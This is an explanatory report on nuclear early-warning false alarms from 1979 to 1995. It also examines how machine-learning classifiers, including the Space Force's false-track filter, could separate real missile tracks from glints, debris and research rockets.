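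Motion can help distinguish a missile from sunlight reflected off clouds. A missile that burns out at an altitude of 200 kilometres after three to five minutes has climbed at an average of roughly a kilometre a second, while a cloud drifts at the speed of the wind. The American Defense Support Program satellites used this difference. Each detector element covered about one square kilometre of the Earth and scanned it every ten seconds. Forden and colleagues explain that a real missile has usually moved into another square by the next scan, while most natural flashes have hardly moved. A reflection can be harder to rule out than a fixed flash because the bright spot may jump from cloud to cloud as the sun's angle changes. A program that joined those flashes into a single track could mistake them for a moving object.

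A plume's brightness changes in a characteristic way as the missile leaves the thick lower air, drops a stage and burns out. According to Postol (2022), in *A Route to Armageddon*, American ground stations compare each track's brightness and position over time with records of known missiles, and use the best match to identify the missile type, launch point and heading. A glint is unlikely to follow any of these patterns, because it would brighten and fade with the sun's angle and the shape of the cloud.

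Sunlight and missile plumes have different infrared spectra. Sunlight is roughly six times as strong at 2.7 micrometres as at 4.5, while the hot carbon dioxide in a plume emits strongly near the longer wavelength. Comparing the two bands can help distinguish a plume from sunlight, although engineers have to allow for the air, which absorbs the bands unequally. American designers tested a two-band sensor on satellites launched from 1975. It is unclear whether Oko had one. Oko did have smaller telescopes that recorded visible light, in which reflected sunlight is strongest, and a program could have compared those images with the infrared signal.

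So a classifier could probably have told this glint from a plume, provided the sensor recorded the differences. Forden and colleagues inferred from drawings that a rotating mirror swept the Soviet satellites' view every three or four seconds. If so, a real missile's climb would have been visible in the data. The American programs distinguished glints from plumes with rules that engineers wrote by hand. A learned classifier might be better at weighing several weak clues at once, for instance when a missile has only just cleared the clouds and has not yet moved far.

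An even simpler rule would have needed no examples. Because the positions of the sun, the satellite and the missile fields are known in advance, a program could calculate when and where a reflection was possible and require more evidence before reporting a launch there. This would increase the chance of missing a real attack at those predictable times and places.

### What the training data would have contained

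A learned classifier needs recordings of both missile plumes and sun glints, and plumes were available to record. Until early 1981 the satellites' tracks lay about 30 degrees west of their final position, and Podvig's 2002 history concludes that the satellites were probably watching American test launches from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. After the move, Cape Canaveral was still in view.

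Glints were the harder part. The system formally entered service in December 1982, and Forden suggests that September 1983 may have been the first time this rare alignment had occurred since then. But the satellites had been watching the missile fields since early 1981, so they had already been through two autumn equinoxes, and Cosmos 1382, launched in June 1982, had been through one. The Soviet system also processed its data on the ground, so engineers could keep a detailed record of the background. Some earlier glints may therefore have been on file, but somebody would have had to notice them and label them as harmless, and there is no sign that anyone did.

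A few examples might not have been enough anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that the alignment occurs for ten minutes a day on ten days of the year, and that suitable high cloud is present on two of them. A year's data would then contain 20 minutes of glint out of about 526,000. A classifier that got only those minutes wrong would still be right 99.996% of the time, and its engineers could easily have accepted it because of that accuracy. Engineers call this problem class imbalance. If high cloud had never coincided with the alignment before September 1983, the recordings would have contained no such glint. That would be distribution shift, a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it meets in use, which can cause it to make wrong classifications with high confidence.

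Simulated glints could have filled the gap, but only if the designers had simulated them accurately. The designers knew about reflections. According to Podvig's 2002 history, the system had so many satellites mainly so that several could watch the same area at once, which made it unlikely that direct sunlight or reflections off clouds would blind them all. RFE/RL reports that a program meant to filter out such reflections already existed, and that it failed. If the reconstruction is right, the designers did not realize that a cloud could act as a mirror and be many times brighter than they expected. Simulations based on the same expectation would have taught a classifier the same mistake.

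Whether a classifier would have rejected the glint depends on what it learned to treat as evidence of a missile. A program that relied mainly on brightness would probably have given the glint a very high score, much as the real program gave it the highest reliability rating. A program that required a climb at missile speed could have rejected a glint it had never seen before, because the glint would not have shown that climb. Training does not guarantee that a network will learn to require the climb, since it uses whatever separates its examples most easily. If all the harmless examples are dim, it can separate them by brightness alone.

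Forden and colleagues report that by 2000 engineers had changed the hardware and software to filter out these events, and that the Russians had over 15 years of recorded natural phenomena to draw on. A classifier trained on that record would probably have recognized a repeat of 1983 as a false alarm. In 1983, a learned classifier might well have failed, and a hand-written test for motion looks like the safer choice.

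### Petrov's reasons as rules

Petrov used the sensor data, but most of what he made of them came from elsewhere:

| Reason | Where it came from | Could a program use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only five missiles | The count came from the satellite, its meaning from beliefs about American war plans | Yes, but somebody has to supply the beliefs |
| A surprise attack was unlikely | Politics and intelligence | Only as a base rate that people set |
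| The system was new and faulty | Experience of working on it | Partly, from a log of past false alarms |
| The rating was suspiciously high | The program's output, and knowledge of how it normally behaved | Yes, as a check for unusual scores |
| The picture showed no missiles | The same satellite | Yes, if the view was clear |
| The radars had detected no missiles | Other sensors | Yes, once the radars could have detected them |

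The number of missiles is the easiest clue to program. The Soviet system already sorted alarms into grades such as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. By Bayes' rule, seeing five missiles lowers the odds of an attack if real attacks rarely begin with five and false alarms often show about that many. To take invented figures, if one American attack in 1,000 began with about five missiles and one false alarm in ten showed that many, seeing five would divide the odds of an attack by 100.

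But there are no data for estimating the first figure. It reflects an opinion about American strategy, and Petrov had heard many times that the United States would open with a massive strike. The rule would fail in a small first strike against command posts or radars. It would also have misled Petrov if sunlight had reflected off hundreds of clouds, because the display would then have matched his idea of a real attack. Chatham House points out that programmers can include the number of missiles in an algorithm but cannot foresee every situation in which it will run.

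The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it seems. Soviet radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning of missiles that take 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, so they couldn't have detected an attack for the first ten minutes or more. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* also notes that the radars would have picked up the missiles only minutes later. Petrov decided within five minutes, when the radar screens would have been empty even in a real attack. A program would have done better than Petrov. It could have calculated when the first warhead should rise above the horizon, then given the radars no weight before that time and a great deal afterwards. That would have settled the matter with ten minutes or so to spare, though the leadership might not have wanted to wait.

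Of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm, his distrust of the machine is the hardest to program. A classifier can report its confidence, but the Oko program did that too, and its high confidence was part of the error. Engineers could add an anomaly detector to flag scores that are too high for the conditions, but it would have needed a record of normal scores, and the system had been on duty for only nine months. Petrov had worked on the algorithms and knew that the system had entered service before it was ready. This probably protected him from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. He told the BBC that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm.

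### Watching from a second angle

A missile's hot plume radiates in every direction, but a mirror reflects sunlight in only one, so a second satellite watching from a different direction should detect a real missile and miss the glint. Forden and colleagues wrote that the Soviet Union apparently adopted this remedy in 1984, when it began to keep a satellite in geosynchronous orbit over the eastern Atlantic as a backup to the others.

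According to Podvig's 2002 history, Cosmos 1546 was launched in March 1984 and reached its station above the equator at 24 degrees west in May. It was the same type of satellite as the others and viewed the missile fields at the same grazing angle, which seems to conflict with the earlier article's "very different viewing angles". Both descriptions can be right because the compass direction differed. Seen from Montana, the new satellite was due east, while the others were to the northeast when they were on watch. A cloud that reflected the sun towards the new satellite would be unlikely to reflect it towards the others at the same moment.

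It is less certain whether the alarm prompted the new satellite. Forden says it was launched simply to provide a second viewing angle. But the Soviet Union had registered the satellite's orbital position with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981, for a more advanced system, and declared that operations would start in 1982. The alarm may have sped up an existing plan.

The second view is a clearly better defence against reflections than a classifier working on a single satellite's data, because it supplies new information and works even if nobody has ever recorded a glint. The two also work well together, since a program can check whether both satellites place the source at the same point and whether it climbs in both views. A second view is still not dual phenomenology, and a software fault could affect both satellites' data because they go to the same control centre. If Chatham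 House is right that other satellites confirmed the 1983 warning, such a fault may have occurred that night, or the overlapping satellites may have been too close in direction to escape the same reflection.

Requiring two satellites to agree also means that when one breaks down, the program must either accept a single satellite's detection and risk a false alarm, or ignore it and risk missing an attack. Russia faced this problem after its backup satellite stopped working in March 1999. For almost five hours a day, no Russian satellite could detect an American launch, and for the rest of the day only one could. A fire at Serpukhov-15 in May 2001 cut contact with the four remaining satellites, and Russia launched a new backup that August.

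Postol argues that Russia's newest satellites still look along the edge of the Earth, because they fly in the same kind of elongated orbit. But the orbit alone doesn't prove this. Podvig wrote in his 2002 history that Russia's second generation of satellites was designed to detect missiles against the Earth's surface, and that some of them would probably have flown in such orbits too. A satellite that looks down constantly sees reflected sunlight, so its software needs to tell a glint from a missile plume at least as well as Oko's did.

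## The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 and other real objects taken for an attack

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars tracked a rocket climbing over the Norwegian Sea. Sunlight had caused the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983, but this time the radars had detected a real object, and their crews had to work out what it was and where it was going. American officers had faced the same questions in October 1979, when a radar detected a spent rocket body falling out of orbit, and in March 1980, when Soviet submarines fired missiles from the Kuril Islands.

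### The launch from Andøya

Norwegian and American scientists launched the rocket at 9:24 a.m. Moscow time from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Higgins's *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, a newspaper report from the following week, describes it as a four-stage Black Brant XII, about 21 metres long and weighing about six tons. It was larger than any of the more than 600 research rockets previously launched from the range. It flew north, away from Russia, and reached a height of about 1,450 kilometres. The Los Angeles Times' *'Missile Attack' on Russia Was Just a Science Probe* (1995) reports that it came down at 9:48 and never came within 185 miles (about 300 kilometres) of the Russian border.

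Podvig names the radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, as the one with the rocket in its field of view. Olenegorsk is roughly 730 kilometres from Andøya, so the curve of the Earth hid the start of the flight:

hidden height = R ÷ cos(d ÷ R) − R

R is the Earth's radius, d is the distance along the ground, and the angle d ÷ R is in radians. The result is about 42 kilometres, and the radar could not detect anything below that height.

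This removed some of the best clues to what the rocket was. Forden and colleagues worked out that the first two stages dropped away too low for the radar to detect. The third also burned out below the horizon, but its momentum carried it into view. It then trailed the fourth stage at about the same speed and distance as a discarded first stage trails a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile. The fourth stage had roughly the speed and height of a Trident during its second-stage burn, and the rocket ejected its nosecone at about the same point as a Trident would. The researchers infer that the radar computers were almost certainly programmed to raise an alarm on these signs, but Russia has never released the official details.

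The Norwegian rocket could have looked like the start of an attack, even though it was alone and flying away from Russia. Its path crossed the route that missiles from the main American Minuteman fields would take to Moscow. A Trident with several warheads could have set off nuclear explosions there, high above the atmosphere, to blind the radars before a larger attack arrived. Russia's satellites were watching the American missile fields and detected no launches, but they could not watch the oceans where the Tridents were. Forden and colleagues estimate that Tridents fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected them.

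### How the alert went up

David Hoffman of The Washington Post reconstructed the alert in an article that Senator Pat Roberts (1998) reprinted in *NATO Expansion*, a speech in the Congressional Record. Much of Hoffman's account relies on Nikolai Devyanin, chief designer of the Russian "nuclear suitcase", a portable terminal called Cheget. The president can use it to permit a launch, but the General Staff controls the launch itself.

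According to Devyanin, the radar operators knew they could be reprimanded for a false alarm. They also remembered 1987, when a German teenager flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed in Red Square. The rocket could have hit the Kola Peninsula, where Russia bases nuclear submarines, in five or six minutes. The operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. A duty general passed the report on rather than risk the blame for a disaster, and it went out over the nuclear command network to three Chegets, held by President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The three talked by telephone and followed the rocket on their terminals. Forden and colleagues mention later reports that the Russians tracked it for about ten minutes, until it was near the top of its flight, before ending the alert.

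Yeltsin said the next day that this was the first time he had used the suitcase. Podvig doubts that he used it on the 25th. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that the terminals were active that day, and some evidence suggests that somebody demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the day after. In Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), a collection of Western and Russian accounts, Podvig says the alarm probably got as far as the command centre of the early-warning army. The collection also quotes Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, who wrote that the computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and that the system activated automatically, all the way up to the suitcase.

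Yeltsin had reasons to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya was going badly, and the story reminded the world that Russia was a nuclear power. The forces that ran the warning system were also trying to avoid a takeover by the missile forces. Military sources were also unreliable that week. On the afternoon of the launch, one told the Interfax news agency that Russia had shot the missile down, and the agency withdrew the story within about an hour. It remains unclear whether Yeltsin joined a conference on the 25th, though Podvig's doubts seem reasonable.

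### How dangerous it was

Two Russians with inside knowledge gave Hoffman different views of the danger. Devyanin said the command system was operating in "combat mode", and it disturbed him that a misplaced document could cause such confusion at the top. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a leading military research institute, saw no danger, "none at all", because he believed no leader would order a launch over one missile, and even a warning of a massive attack might not be enough. Both statements can be true, since a command system can switch to combat mode while its users are nowhere near firing.

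Other accounts differ on how far the alert spread. Former CIA director James Woolsey told Congress that the Russians went on some sort of alert, but not a full strategic one. A short history by the US European Command (EUCOM) says submarine commanders were ordered to prepare for retaliation, and its headline says Russia almost launched an attack, but it gives no evidence for either claim. According to Sokov, the alert reportedly never reached the launch crews at the missile bases.

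Podvig's argument from procedure, which he also made about 1983, is the strongest reason to think the danger was low. Even with the network running, the leaders could at most have issued the preliminary command, and there is no account of them doing so. Podvig rated the danger at three out of ten.

Postol (2015), in *How a nuclear near-miss in '95 would be a disaster today*, argued that Russia might have launched if the same track had appeared during a political crisis, because its leaders would have had to assume that a blinding attack was hiding many more warheads still below the radar horizon. Forden and colleagues similarly argued that a good outcome in 1995 hardly guarantees one next time. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, the Russian military concluded instead that the system had stopped the alarm at the right time. Both views fit the facts, but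 the incident cannot show how the same people would have judged the same track if they had already been expecting an attack.

### The American alerts of October 1979 and March 1980

Between January 1979 and June 1980, American command posts held 147 missile display conferences, about two a week, to evaluate detections that might threaten North America, according to Hart and Goldwater. Only four alerts in that period went up to a threat assessment conference. False data inside NORAD's equipment caused two, and real objects caused the other two.

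On 3 October 1979, a falling rocket body produced a report of a launch and an impact. The senators trace this alert to the radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, and GAO lists the event in the same words. On its next page, however, GAO contradicts both the senators and its own list by attributing the alert of 15 March 1980 to Mount Hebo.

Geometry supports the senators' account. The March alert began with missiles fired from the Kuril Islands, about 6,000 kilometres from Oregon. By the formula above, a missile over the islands would have had to climb more than 4,000 kilometres to clear Mount Hebo's horizon, far higher than that type of missile flies. GAO probably mixed up the two dates.

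It may seem odd that a computer found a launch point and an impact point for something in orbit. One likely explanation is that a small error in direction is enough. If an object moves at the speed needed for a circular orbit, but at an angle γ to the horizontal, the lowest point of its path is

lowest distance from the Earth's centre = r × (1 − sin γ)

where r is its present distance from the centre. For an object 150 kilometres up, an angle of 1.3 degrees puts the lowest point on the ground. A radar that measured the direction slightly wrong would produce a path that cut through the Earth's surface. A program that extended this path in both directions would find a place where the object "took off" and another where it would land.

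The rocket body's speed should have shown that it was not a missile. An object in low orbit moves at about 7.8 kilometres a second, while a missile needs less than 5 to fly 3,000 kilometres and less than 7 to fly 8,000. If the radar measured speed well, a rule comparing the measured speed with these figures could have rejected the rocket body within seconds. A learned classifier would probably find the same rule, but machine learning is not needed for this.

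The March alert was harder to judge. According to GAO, one of the four SS-N-6 missiles seemed, from its direction and trajectory, to be headed for the United States. A missile's threat fan, the area it could hit, is wide while the motor burns, because observers don't know when the motor will stop, and narrows quickly after burnout.

A program that recognised the missile type could have narrowed the fan earlier. Western estimates put the maximum range of the SS-N-6 at about 3,000 kilometres, enough to reach the outer Aleutian Islands from the Kurils but not the American mainland. That would have ruled out an attack on American cities, but not one on Shemya, in the outer Aleutians. An attacker might well start there because the island held one of the American warning radars.

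### What a classifier could learn from the track

The table compares the research rocket with a Trident on an ordinary flight, using features of their tracks that a classifier could use. The last three rows are inferred from the physics of the two flights.

| Feature | When the radar could measure it | Black Brant XII | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent stage behind the missile | Once both had cleared the horizon | Third stage | First stage |
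| Speed and height under power | Until burnout, 93 seconds after launch | Like a Trident's second stage | The same |
| Nosecone ejection | At a similar height for both | Yes | Yes |
| Further acceleration | Soon after burnout | None | A third stage fires |
| Launch point | By extending the track backwards | Andøya | At sea |
| Impact point | Within a minute or so of burnout | Arctic Ocean | The target |

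The earliest features were misleading. The radar probably observed well under a minute of powered flight, and nearly everything it could measure in that time matched a Trident. A classifier that had to produce its output at burnout would probably have misidentified the rocket.

The launch point was a better clue, but not a decisive one. Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the Russian radar forces, recalled that the duty officer reported a missile launched from Norwegian territory. This suggested that it was not a Trident, since Tridents are launched from submarines. But Andøya is on the coast, and the radar had not detected the first 42 kilometres of the climb. An error of a few tens of kilometres in reconstructing that part of the path would have put the launch point at sea.

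After burnout, gravity alone governs the flight, so a program can calculate the impact point from position and velocity. How long this takes depends on how well the radar measures velocity. If the radar makes N measurements of position, one every Δt seconds, each with an error of σ, then

velocity error = (σ ÷ Δt) × √(12 ÷ [N × (N² − 1)])

The error in the predicted impact point is at most roughly the velocity error multiplied by the remaining flight time, which was about 22 minutes. A hypothetical radar with an error of one kilometre and a measurement every five seconds could predict the impact point to within about 190 kilometres after ten seconds of coasting, and to within about 20 after a minute. The rocket came down more than 1,000 kilometres from the Russian mainland. Yeltsin boasted that the military knew the speed, trajectory and landing place in under a minute, and these figures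 make that believable.

Sokolov was about right that the rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometres on a different trajectory. A rocket that can lift its payload 1,450 kilometres can carry it about twice that distance along the ground at the best angle, or somewhat more because the Earth is round. Sokolov was wrong that Moscow was 3,500 kilometres away, as it is only about 1,850 kilometres from Andøya. A program that judged danger by the rocket's range would have raised the alarm, but one that used the predicted impact point would have cleared the rocket about two and a half minutes after launch.

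The predicted impact point would have ruled out only a strike on Russian territory, though. A warhead meant to blind radars explodes near the top of its path, so its impact point is irrelevant. The Black Brant took about 12 minutes to reach the top. The possibility of a blinding attack may be why the alert lasted around ten minutes even though the landing place was known much earlier. The missing third-stage burn would have been evidence against a Trident, but an attacker who only wanted height might have flown an unusual trajectory. Evidence about launches elsewhere could have settled the question faster than more minutes of radar tracking, but the Russians had it only for the American missile fields, not for the oceans.

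The classifier's answer would also have depended on its training data. Examples of Tridents near Norway would have had to be simulated. The research rockets in the record, more than 600 of which are described in Hoffman's article, were all smaller than the Black Brant XII. The new rocket's early features were closer to those of the simulated missiles than to those of the real research rockets, so a classifier with only those two classes would probably have chosen "missile". A third answer, "unknown", would have been more accurate, and it is in effect what the radar crew reported.

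### Launch notices and the catalogue of orbiting objects

Norway's foreign ministry announced the launch in a letter to the embassies in Oslo on 21 December 1994. According to EUCOM, Norway notified thirty countries. The letter named the Black Brant XII and the range, and gave a launch period from 15 January to 10 February with a daily window of seven hours. It also listed where each stage should fall, with the third due at about 73 degrees north and the fourth at about 86, each inside an ellipse of stated size.

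The radar had both the third and the fourth stage in view, so a program could have calculated where each would land and compared the results with the two ellipses. An attack would have been unlikely to match both by chance. The check needs no machine learning, only a computer-readable notice and the impact-point calculation that warning systems already perform.

The notice would also have changed the odds before the radar detected anything. The window covered 189 hours, so the chance that the Black Brant would fly in any one of them was about 1 in 189. If the chance of an attack in an ordinary hour is 1 in 10 million, the invented figure used earlier, the research rocket would be about 53,000 times more likely than an attack, even if the track looked exactly like the start of one. With the crisis figure of 1 in 1,000, the rocket would be only about five times more likely. The crisis result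 supports Postol's worry, but the calculation exaggerates the danger because few attacks would begin with one missile from the Norwegian Sea.

A launch notice is stronger evidence when its window is shorter. EUROCONTROL's *Isar Spectrum Mission 2 Launch Andøya Spaceport* (2025), an air-traffic notice for a commercial rocket, lists a launch window of 50 minutes a day over two periods totalling 26 days, or less than 22 hours in all.

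An attacker could abuse such a check by reading the notice and firing a missile from near Andøya during the announced window, when a launch there would arouse least suspicion. The program should therefore use a notice to explain only one track, and restore the alarm if the object accelerates again or leaves the announced path. It should never ignore the whole area while the window is open.

A catalogue of orbiting objects can do the same for falling debris. GAO notes that NORAD's Space Computational Center tracked every man-made satellite and predicted its orbital decay and impact, so the rocket body of October 1979 was probably in NORAD's records. It is unclear whether anyone checked the radar's report against those records before calling the conference.

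The comparison is difficult in this situation because the thin upper air slows a low object by an amount that varies from day to day, so it may arrive earlier or later than predicted. An error of one minute puts it about 470 kilometres from its expected position. The plane of its orbit changes much less, so a program should look for an object travelling along the expected path within some minutes of the expected time. A small trained model might help to predict the drag, but for most objects an ordinary orbital calculation would be enough.

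### Where the warning about the launch stopped

The Norwegian letter probably reached Moscow, although Roberts told the Senate that it "got lost in the mail". In The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*, Yury Fokin of the Russian Foreign Ministry said that his ministry had passed the announcement to the Defence Ministry on 28 and 30 December. Fokin had an interest in blaming the other ministry, which refused to comment. But a government spokesman had already acknowledged in The Moscow Times' *False Report Of Missile Attack Sets Off Alarm* that Norway had fully informed Moscow. The notice seems to have stopped somewhere between the Defence Ministry and the radar crew.

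The crew might also have misunderstood the letter, which did not give the rocket's size or how high it would fly. After so many small rockets, an officer could easily have expected another small one. Podvig mentions the rocket's unusual size as a possible contributing factor.

A program that relied on the Defence Ministry to enter the notice would have failed when the ministry did. Higgins reports that Norway also posted a notice on the international network used by air traffic control and airlines, and broadcast the time and place on shipping frequencies on the day of the launch. A program connected to the aviation network could have picked up the notice without any ministry's help. But commanders might hesitate to let outside data into a warning system, since somebody could plant a false notice.

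The 1995 failure was therefore mainly a failure to pass on a message. The rocket also went unrecognized for the first minute or two, but a crew that knew about the launch would have had a ready explanation for what they were tracking. A later launch supports this. In January 1999 Norway fired another research rocket after notifying Russia, and a spokesman for the Strategic Missile Forces announced that the warning sensors had detected it and confirmed that it posed no threat (Jamestown Foundation, *Norwegian Missile Launch a "Routine" Event This Time*, 1999). The foundation credited better communication between the ministries and perhaps better computers. One launch cannot show how much each contributed, but the notice alone would be enough to explain the outcome.

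Governments mostly treated the problem as one of communication. According to Chatham House, the 1988 US-Soviet agreement on notifying missile launches did not cover scientific rockets. Norway changed its notification procedures after the incident. In December 2000 the United States and Russia signed a broader agreement. A Pentagon official named the 1995 incident as one of the main reasons for it, according to Bleek (2001), in *U.S., Russia Sign Missile- and Space-Launch Notification Deal*. The agreement required notice of ballistic missile launches with a range or height above 500 kilometres, and made notice of space launches the norm, with exceptions. It also called for voluntary notice of satellites forced out of orbit and of scientific experiments that could disturb warning radars.

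Such agreements would help most with launches like the one in 1995. With notice of the training exercise of March 1980, American officers would have expected four missiles, but they would still have had to check where the fourth was heading. No government could have announced in advance exactly when and where the rocket body of October 1979 would come down, so officers would have had to rely on the catalogue and the speed test.

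## The machine-learning filter built for US missile-warning satellites

In 2022 a team at Space Systems Command won an internal competition with a plan to train a classifier on the records of American missile-warning satellites. The defence company Northrop Grumman developed the software, which the Space Force calls False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. A false track is one that the computer forms from something other than a missile. The command's own account, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), puts the prize at $3 million and the total budget at $5.4 million.

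### What the filter does

The geosynchronous satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System each carry two infrared sensors. According to a fact sheet from Space Systems Command, one scans the Earth continuously for strategic warning, while the other moves between areas of interest and stares at them. The satellites send down raw data and their own processors' detections. Ground computers join detections into tracks, and operators judge the tracks. The filter works between those two steps. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the filter was meant for tracks from the geosynchronous satellites and would run in the ground stations.

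The filter examines dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and rates the track as real or false in real time. Its designers drew on logs from the operational system. John Stengel, a director at Northrop, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the filter relies on profiles, meaning proven characteristics of missiles such as speed, shape and altitude. The public accounts do not include the type of classifier, the full list of features or the threshold.

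The false tracks do not arise because large missiles are hard to detect. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) calculates how far the signal from a plume exceeds the sensor's noise:

signal-to-noise ratio = I ÷ (r² × N)

Here I is the plume's infrared intensity, r is the distance to the satellite, and N is the weakest signal the sensor can tell from its own noise. For an ICBM seen from geosynchronous orbit, the ratio is about 780,000. For the hot airframe of an SR-71, a fast American spy plane, it is 7.8, still enough for detection. A sensor this sensitive will also pick up many fires and explosions. CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)* says the satellites supply data on thousands of non-missile events a year, including plane crashes.

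Noise also causes false detections. The same calculation allows one in every million tests, so a satellite that tested each of the roughly 216 million square kilometres of the Earth's disk would produce about 200 false detections per scan. Joining detections into tracks removes most of these, because random noise seldom moves like a missile, but some remain. Stengel said that the number of false tracks grows as the sensors become more sensitive.

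This filter is built for the kind of error that caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when a computer mistook something else in a satellite's view for missiles. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995 had other causes.

"Real" here also means only that there is a missile, not that a nuclear attack is under way. A test launch presumably counts as real, as does a short-range missile fired at a Ukrainian city, because others determine the missile's purpose.

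### The published figures

Sodders reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, and that there are some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Few of these can be alarms in the ordinary sense, since most presumably go no further than the operator who dismisses them. The two figures together imply

real events a month = 6,500 ÷ 1,201 ≈ 5.4

An 80% cut would leave about 1,300 false tracks a month, so a new track would reach the operators every 33 minutes on average instead of every six or seven. This would greatly reduce the demands on their attention. If the filter kept every real track, the odds that a track was real would rise fivefold, from 1:1,200 to 1:240, but a track that passed the filter would still be false more than 99% of the time. Operators would still do most of the sorting of missiles from other things.

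The filter probably saves commanders less time than it saves operators. A filter tends to remove the easiest cases first, which are the tracks operators already dismiss quickly. The rare false track that looks enough like a missile to fool a trained crew is also the most likely to get past the filter.

Five real events a month is surprisingly few. In 2016 an Air Force colonel quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine said a typical year had more than 300 missile events and 10,000 "events of interest", which is about 25 missile events a month and 33 events of interest for each one. A Lockheed Martin executive quoted in Futurism's *Tracking Missiles* put the worldwide total at more than 1,000 ballistic missile launches a year. Aviation Week's *Spacecom* reported that the American military had tracked more than 11,000 launches since Russia invaded Ukraine. The head of US Space Command gave that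 figure on 18 April 2023, at the conference opening described in Space Operations Command's *USSPACECOM Commander highlights significant progress in kick off to Space Symposium 38*, so it averages about 800 a month. SpaceNews described the 11,000 as "indications and warnings" given to allies, and one launch may have produced several of those. Even so, the difference is far too large for double counting to explain.

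One explanation is that an "event" is something other than a launch, perhaps a whole salvo, or only a launch that called for a strategic warning. Stengel said the filter must not lose any "real event or real missile", which suggests that the two differ. The ratio might also date from before the war in Ukraine, or cover only some of the satellites. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop has published a definition of "event", so outsiders have to guess what it means when they use the ratio to calculate other figures.

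### What a study without misses can prove

The main evidence for the filter is a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks. According to Sodders, it showed that the filter could cut false tracks by 80% "without discarding any real-world events". How reassuring this is depends on how many of the tracks were real, which the Space Force has not published.

Suppose that the study had the same mix as ordinary operations. It would then have covered about 15 months of tracks and held about 83 real ones. If the filter wrongly discards a share p of all real tracks, its chance of getting through n of them without a miss is (1 − p) to the power n. Statisticians conventionally take as an upper limit the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

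(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 83 real tracks, the upper limit on the miss rate is 3.6%. A filter that discarded one real missile in 28 would have passed this test without a miss about one time in 20. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 real tracks without a miss, which would take 46 years to collect at 5.4 a month.

The results change considerably if "real events" are more common than the ratio implies. The table holds the total at 6,500 tracks a month and varies only the number of real ones.

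| Source of the number of real events | Real events a month | False tracks per real event | The same after an 80% cut | Real tracks in a study of 100,000 | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official ratio of 1,200 to 1 | 5.4 | 1,200 | 240 | 83 | 3.6% |
| 300 missile events a year | 25 | 260 | 52 | 385 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 ballistic missiles a year | 83 | 77 | 15 | 1,280 | 0.2% |
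| 11,000 launches in 14 months | 800 | 7 | 1.4 | 12,300 | 0.02% |

The developers may also have added real tracks from older records, which would be sensible. In that case, the limit could be low regardless of the monthly mix.

A perfect record can also come from how engineers set the threshold. They could have scored all the tracks and put the threshold just below the lowest-scoring real one. Every real track would then pass, and the 80% would be the share of false tracks that scored below the threshold. A new real track from the same population would have a 1 ÷ (n + 1) chance of scoring lower than all n earlier real ones, or about 1.2% with 83 tracks. That holds only if the engineers trained the classifier on other tracks. If they trained and tested it on the same ones, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would handle new missiles. Sodders does not mention a separate test set.

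The labels marking which tracks in the logs were real may also be unreliable, because they probably came from the operators' own verdicts at the time. If an operator once dismissed a real launch as a fire, the log would list that track as false. The classifier would learn the mistake, and the study would count it as a correct answer. *Comparing a gradient boosting algorithm to the GOES FDC for wildfire detection* (2026) avoids this kind of problem by labeling images from a geosynchronous weather satellite with data from a different instrument in low orbit. For missiles, the labels could come from radar tracks or announced test launches.

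All these limits assume that future missiles resemble those in the logs. A few percent of independent errors would not hide a large attack, since losing seven tracks out of 200 would leave 193 on the screen. But if a new type of missile burns or climbs in a way that the filter associates with false tracks, the filter could make the same error on every one of them and reject them all. Stengel acknowledged the problem in general terms, saying that Northrop would have to add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios. It can do so only after somebody has observed the weapon or guessed how it flies.

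### Hiding a doubtful track or marking it

Accounts differ on what happens to a track that the filter rates as false. Sodders says the filter's purpose is to reduce the false events "presented to operators". Anita McCorvey, who led the winning team, told Sodders that eliminating false tracks was essential in a conflict and that she wanted to minimise what an operator has to read. Both descriptions suggest that the filter removes tracks from view. Stengel said the system would still show the operator the track, labelled as one that "doesn't seem like a real missile", and leave the decision to a person.

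Whether the filter hides tracks or only marks them matters more than another few points of accuracy would. If it hides them, each real missile it misjudges is missed unless another satellite or a radar detects it. Marking gives the operator a chance to catch the error but saves less work. For example, if 80% of tracks are marked and each marked track takes a quarter of the usual time to check, the workload falls by 60% rather than 80%.

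Operators may also rarely catch the filter's mistakes. On the official figures, the filter would mark about 5,200 tracks a month as false. Even at the 3.6% limit, only about one real missile would be among them every five months, or one in some 27,000 marked tracks. Someone who checks thousands of marked tracks and never finds a missile will probably stop checking carefully, and marking tracks would then have much the same effect as hiding them. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes a similar combination of classifier and false-data filter, which its developers tried with six Space Force operators.

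Both accounts could be accurate if doubtful tracks move to a second list that operators can open. The design may also have changed in the two months between the reports. Stengel's account is the better guide to what Northrop was building because it is later and comes from the company that wrote the software, though a company has good reason to reassure the public that people remain in charge.

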